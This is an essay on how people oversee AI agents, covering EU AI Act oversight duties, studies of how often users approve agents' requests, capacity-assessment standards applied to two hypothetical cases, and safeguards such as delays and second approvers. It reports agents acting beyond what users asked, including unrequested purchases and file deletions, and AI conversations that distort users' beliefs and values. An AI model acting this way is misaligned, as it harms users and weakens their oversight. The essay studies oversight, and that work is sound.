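The European Union's AI Act lists what human overseers of high-risk AI systems should be able to do. *Article 14* requires companies that supply these systems to design them so that overseers can do these things, and *Article 26* requires organizations that use the systems to choose suitable overseers. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others.

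| What the Act expects | Closest of the four abilities | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong | Understanding | Concerns the machine more than the consequences of a choice |
| Interpret its output correctly | Understanding and reasoning | Requires skill with a particular tool |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Appreciation | The fact to accept about oneself is a common human weakness, not an illness |
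| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Expressing a choice | Requires a willingness to disagree with the system |
| Stop the system safely | None | Depends mainly on the controls |
| Have competence, training, authority and support | None | Concerns the job and the employer as well as the person |

Neither article mentions the overseer's emotions or values. An overseer who did not care what happened could meet every requirement in the table, just as an indifferent patient can pass the standard interview. But the purpose of oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The law therefore sets the values for the overseer, whereas a doctor has to accept the patient's own.

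These rules would not help most users of personal agents. Article 26 applies to "deployers", and the definition quoted by the standards organization VDE excludes anyone using an AI system for a personal, non-professional activity. A personal assistant that moves its user's money probably doesn't count as high-risk either.

### How people approve agents' requests

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97 percent of its coding agent's requests for permission but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. People may think harder about a plan than about a single command, although a plan also gives them more to dislike.

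Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used these results to justify asking users less often. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

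Some programmers admit that they approve agents' requests without reading them carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default. Three quarters paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

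Evidence from people outside the software industry is more relevant to personal agents. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 of them to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action separately allowed these actions 40 percent of the time. About a third approved unrequested travel insurance and airport lounge access, and the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet. No real money or files were at risk, which may have made participants more relaxed.

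The wording of an agent's request for approval can also make an informed decision impossible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not explain what the action would do. A short command that looks routine can run a script whose contents the user never sees.

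These people may all have had capacity. A person can have all four abilities without using them on a request that comes after dozens of earlier ones. Testing users for capacity would not prevent careless approvals, because most users would pass. If the test treated careless approval as incapacity, most of Anthropic's testers would fail it, which would violate inclusivity. The figures show that an approval is poor evidence of a considered decision. A user can approve by pressing a button, whereas a patient in a capacity interview has to explain the treatment in their own words.

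### When an AI influences what a person values

An AI agent that asks a person to approve an action may also have helped form the person's wish for it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They counted a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs were inaccurate, their value judgements were not true to their own values, or their actions did not fit those values. This definition is close to combining the appreciation standard with authenticity.

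An AI model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to cause each kind of distortion. Anthropic gives the rates in its summary of the study.

| Severe potential to distort | Share of conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | The AI confirms that the user is the target of a conspiracy |
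| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | The user relies on the AI to decide what is right or wrong |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many personal decisions to the AI |

Milder forms were much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential was most common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. More vulnerable users were more likely to have conversations with the potential for distortion, though this does not show that their vulnerability caused it.

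Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because one can seldom tell from a transcript what a person really values. They found signs that people had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Some users had sent a message the AI wrote and then said "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no case in which a person had clearly adopted a distorted value judgement. That isn't very reassuring, since someone who has adopted an AI's values as their own has no reason to complain.

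In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, they gave higher ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but stayed high when users had acted on a false belief. A person's satisfaction at the time is therefore a weak guide to whether a choice is their own, and the endorsement test of authenticity has the same weakness.

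The study covers chats rather than approvals of an agent's actions, so nobody knows how often an agent persuades a user to want something and then gets the user's consent to it.

### A widow gives away her savings

Suppose Helen's husband died nine days ago. At two in the morning she tells her AI agent to give $150,000, nearly all her savings, to the hospice that cared for him. The agent prepares the transfer, shows her the amount and warns her that the bank cannot reverse the payment. Helen approves it.

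She meets the four-abilities standard if she can explain what the transfer will do, accepts that she will have only her pension to live on, compares the gift with a smaller one and states a clear choice. Her approval alone shows only that she made a choice. Her grief counts against her only if it keeps her from doing any of these four things.

An assessor testing her ability to value would ask why she wants to do it. She might say that her pension covers her needs and that she and her husband had always meant to leave the hospice something. In that case she has values and is using them. If she says that money means nothing now and she doesn't care what becomes of her, she may have lost touch with concerns that would normally matter to her. Harcarik and colleagues would still require evidence that some dysfunction explains this, and it is unclear from their account whether ordinary grief counts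 as a dysfunction.

Authenticity is slightly easier to investigate here than in a hospital. Helen's messages to the agent may show whether she thought of the gift herself or the agent suggested it after she wrote about feeling guilty. If the agent suggested it, an assessor has a specific reason for doubt and can remind her where the idea came from, then ask whether she still wants to make the gift. But the messages include only what she typed. She may have discussed the gift with her husband for years, and as Ahlin argued, no observer can assemble a complete history of a desire.

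Under Hawkins's welfare test, Helen's gift could be a serious prudential mistake, since it is irrevocable and she could easily give less or wait until spring. As with Donna's shock, it is uncertain whether nine days of grief counts as a condition that makes such mistakes more common. Helen is also acting for other people's benefit, and Hawkins suggests that assessors should rule out such motives before counting the harm against her. The test would probably leave the decision with her.

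The four-abilities model with a presumption of capacity seems the best legal standard for Helen. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects her right to decide unwisely and requires others to take all practicable steps to help her before concluding that she cannot decide. The ability to value can suggest useful questions. A relative or bank employee who asked Helen what she would live on next year would learn more than they would from a third warning on her screen, without having to judge whether a hospice deserves the money.

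Value neutrality protects Helen for the same reason it protects patients. Many people would admire a gift to a hospice but doubt her capacity if she sent the same sum to a fortune-teller. If her reasoning and the cost to her are the same, the recipient should not affect the judgment of her capacity. An assessor may still ask whether the fortune-teller has deceived her, because that question concerns her beliefs.

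### A manager deletes other people's records

Marcus runs the office of a housing association. An AI agent clearing the association's storage requests approval to permanently delete 40,000 repair records, and Marcus approves because he is over budget. Tenants need the records to prove how long they have lived with damp or broken heating, and the repair team uses them to find recurring faults.

| Definition of capacity | What an assessor would ask about Marcus | Likely answer | What the question leaves out |
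|---|---|---|---|
| Four abilities | Does he understand the deletion, accept how it affects him and reason from his aims? | Yes, it will bring him under budget | How it affects the tenants |
| Ability to value | Does something matter to him here, and can he act on it? | Yes, cost and tidiness | Whether his job lets him put these first |
| Authenticity | Are these values his own? | Yes, he has always hated clutter | Whether the people affected share them |
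| Welfare | Is he making a serious mistake about his own good? | No, he may even get a bonus | Everyone else's good |

Marcus has capacity under all four definitions, but his approval is still wrong. Philosophers and lawyers developed these definitions for people choosing for themselves. Value neutrality lets a patient rank anything above their health because it is their own life, but Marcus is not free to rank a tidy budget above his tenants' legal claims. His employer may tell him which values to apply, and he would do his job better by following a records policy that bores him than by acting on a sincere dislike of old files.

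The welfare test fails for a similar reason. It is meant to protect the person who chooses, so a choice that benefits Marcus at the tenants' expense passes. An assessor could add up everyone's welfare instead, but that would test whether the decision was right, not whether Marcus can look after his own interests.

Under the *Mental Capacity Act*, too, people may make unwise decisions for themselves, but anyone who acts for a person without capacity must act in that person's best interests. Even that rule doesn't quite fit Marcus, because most of his tenants can speak for themselves, and he shouldn't decide what is best for them when he could ask them.

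Deciding for other people calls for different standards. One concerns role, meaning whether deleting these records is part of Marcus's job and whether he knows enough to do it. Article 26 of the AI Act covers this by requiring competence, training and authority. To check the knowledge, an organization might adapt a proposal from *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which is to test whether people who make safety decisions about the most advanced AI systems can reason about the decision, explain it, predict what will happen, challenge it and revise it. Marcus's employer could ask him to predict who will look for the records next year. If he could not, he might rely on an archivist who could, provided he had good reason to trust the archivist.

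Marcus must also be accountable, so he should record his reasons and answer for them if a tenant loses a claim. Patients don't have to explain their decisions to anyone, but the ability to explain a decision is a fair requirement of a manager's job.

The people affected also need a say. Getting consent from every tenant may be impractical, but Marcus could announce the deletion and give people a month to object or ask for a copy. Someone whose claim depends on a record should be able to keep it, even if Marcus has good reasons to delete it.

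Mistakes about Marcus also have different consequences. Wrongly finding Helen incapable takes away her right to control her own money. If Marcus's employer gives the task to someone else, he loses a duty but keeps all his rights. The employer can therefore set a higher standard for him than the law sets for Helen, and doesn't need to show that he lacks capacity. The standard should still concern how he does the work. Inferring inability from a diagnosis is as unfair in an office as in a hospital, so his past depression isn't a fair reason to remove him.

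Some decisions fall between the two cases. If Helen's savings also support a disabled son, or half the money belongs to her husband's estate, she is partly in Marcus's position. Her right to make unwise decisions does not cover the money that other people depend on.

### Why not screen the users

A company could try to protect people like Helen by having its software refuse the transfer when it detects grief, depression or unusual values. The argument for this is that the harm can be permanent and an agent may notice things that nobody else sees. Anthropic suggests studying distortion at the level of individual users, so that safeguards can respond to patterns that develop over time. Such a safeguard might prompt the model to ask a vulnerable person a question or suggest talking to a friend, but refusing to carry out that person's decision would be much harder to justify.

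Screening would exclude people who have just lost a partner, when they may need an agent's help more than usual to pay for a funeral or cancel subscriptions. People with a long-term mental illness could lose that help permanently. Autistic users might fail a test of emotion because they write about a death in a matter-of-fact way.

Screening would also require surveillance. To judge whether a gift is out of character, the software would have to examine months of a person's messages, spending and moods. Sharma and colleagues designed their study so that no researcher read an identifiable person's conversation, but a screening system would have to attach a judgement to a particular account. The company holding that judgement might sell other products to the same person, or might refuse too many transactions because it feared being sued.

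The judgements would often be wrong. Over 95 percent of the ratings in Sharma and colleagues' validation test were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so software could be that close and still rate a moderate case as severe. If one approval in 300 came from a severely vulnerable person, a screen that classified 90 percent of both groups correctly would still be wrong about 97 percent of the people it flagged. Even the people it flagged correctly might be able to decide, because being vulnerable is not the same as lacking capacity. Doctors can at least talk to a patient before they reach a conclusion, and the patient can challenge them in court.

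### Delay, reversal and a second person

Safeguards can instead depend on the action. A bank or an agent's developer could hold every irreversible transfer above a certain share of a person's savings for, say, 30 days, and let the person cancel it before then. Nobody would have to decide whether Helen was thinking clearly. The delay would also achieve part of what Hawkins wants, since a gift Helen can still cancel is not irrevocable and so not yet a serious prudential mistake. If she still wants to make the gift after 30 days, the money would go to the hospice.

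Delay is far easier to justify here than in a medical emergency, because the hospice can wait. But some payments are urgent, such as a deposit on a house or bail for a relative, and a compulsory delay would place every adult under slight suspicion. A short delay would reduce these problems if people could ask a human employee for an exception. Thirty days may also be too short for someone in deep grief.

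Deletions are usually easier to make reversible. The agent could move Marcus's records to cheap storage for a year before erasing them. One programmer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed relies on backups and prefers to do any justified deletion personally. Salerno and colleagues recommend that agents make clear whether an action can be undone. Making actions reversible doesn't work when the law requires an organization to erase personal data, or when a sent message has already caused harm.

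A second approver suits Marcus's case better than Helen's. When a high-risk system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 of the AI Act already requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Marcus's second approver should be someone who uses the records, such as the head of the repair team, because another manager with the same budget problem would probably make the same mistake. If two people each caught 13.6 percent of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and their lapses were independent, together they would catch only about 25 percent. The second approver needs to receive few requests and have enough time to read them.

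Requiring Helen to get someone else's permission would take away part of her right to decide, and a daughter who expects to inherit the money is not a neutral judge. Helen could choose a trusted person in advance and ask her agent to consult them about large gifts. That would be voluntary, like an advance instruction made before an illness. But few people may take such precautions. When Yan let 35 participants set rules before the simulated day began, they chose "never" for only 16 of 140 rules and "ask" for 114. When the agent then asked them about actions beyond their original requests, they approved two thirds of those actions.
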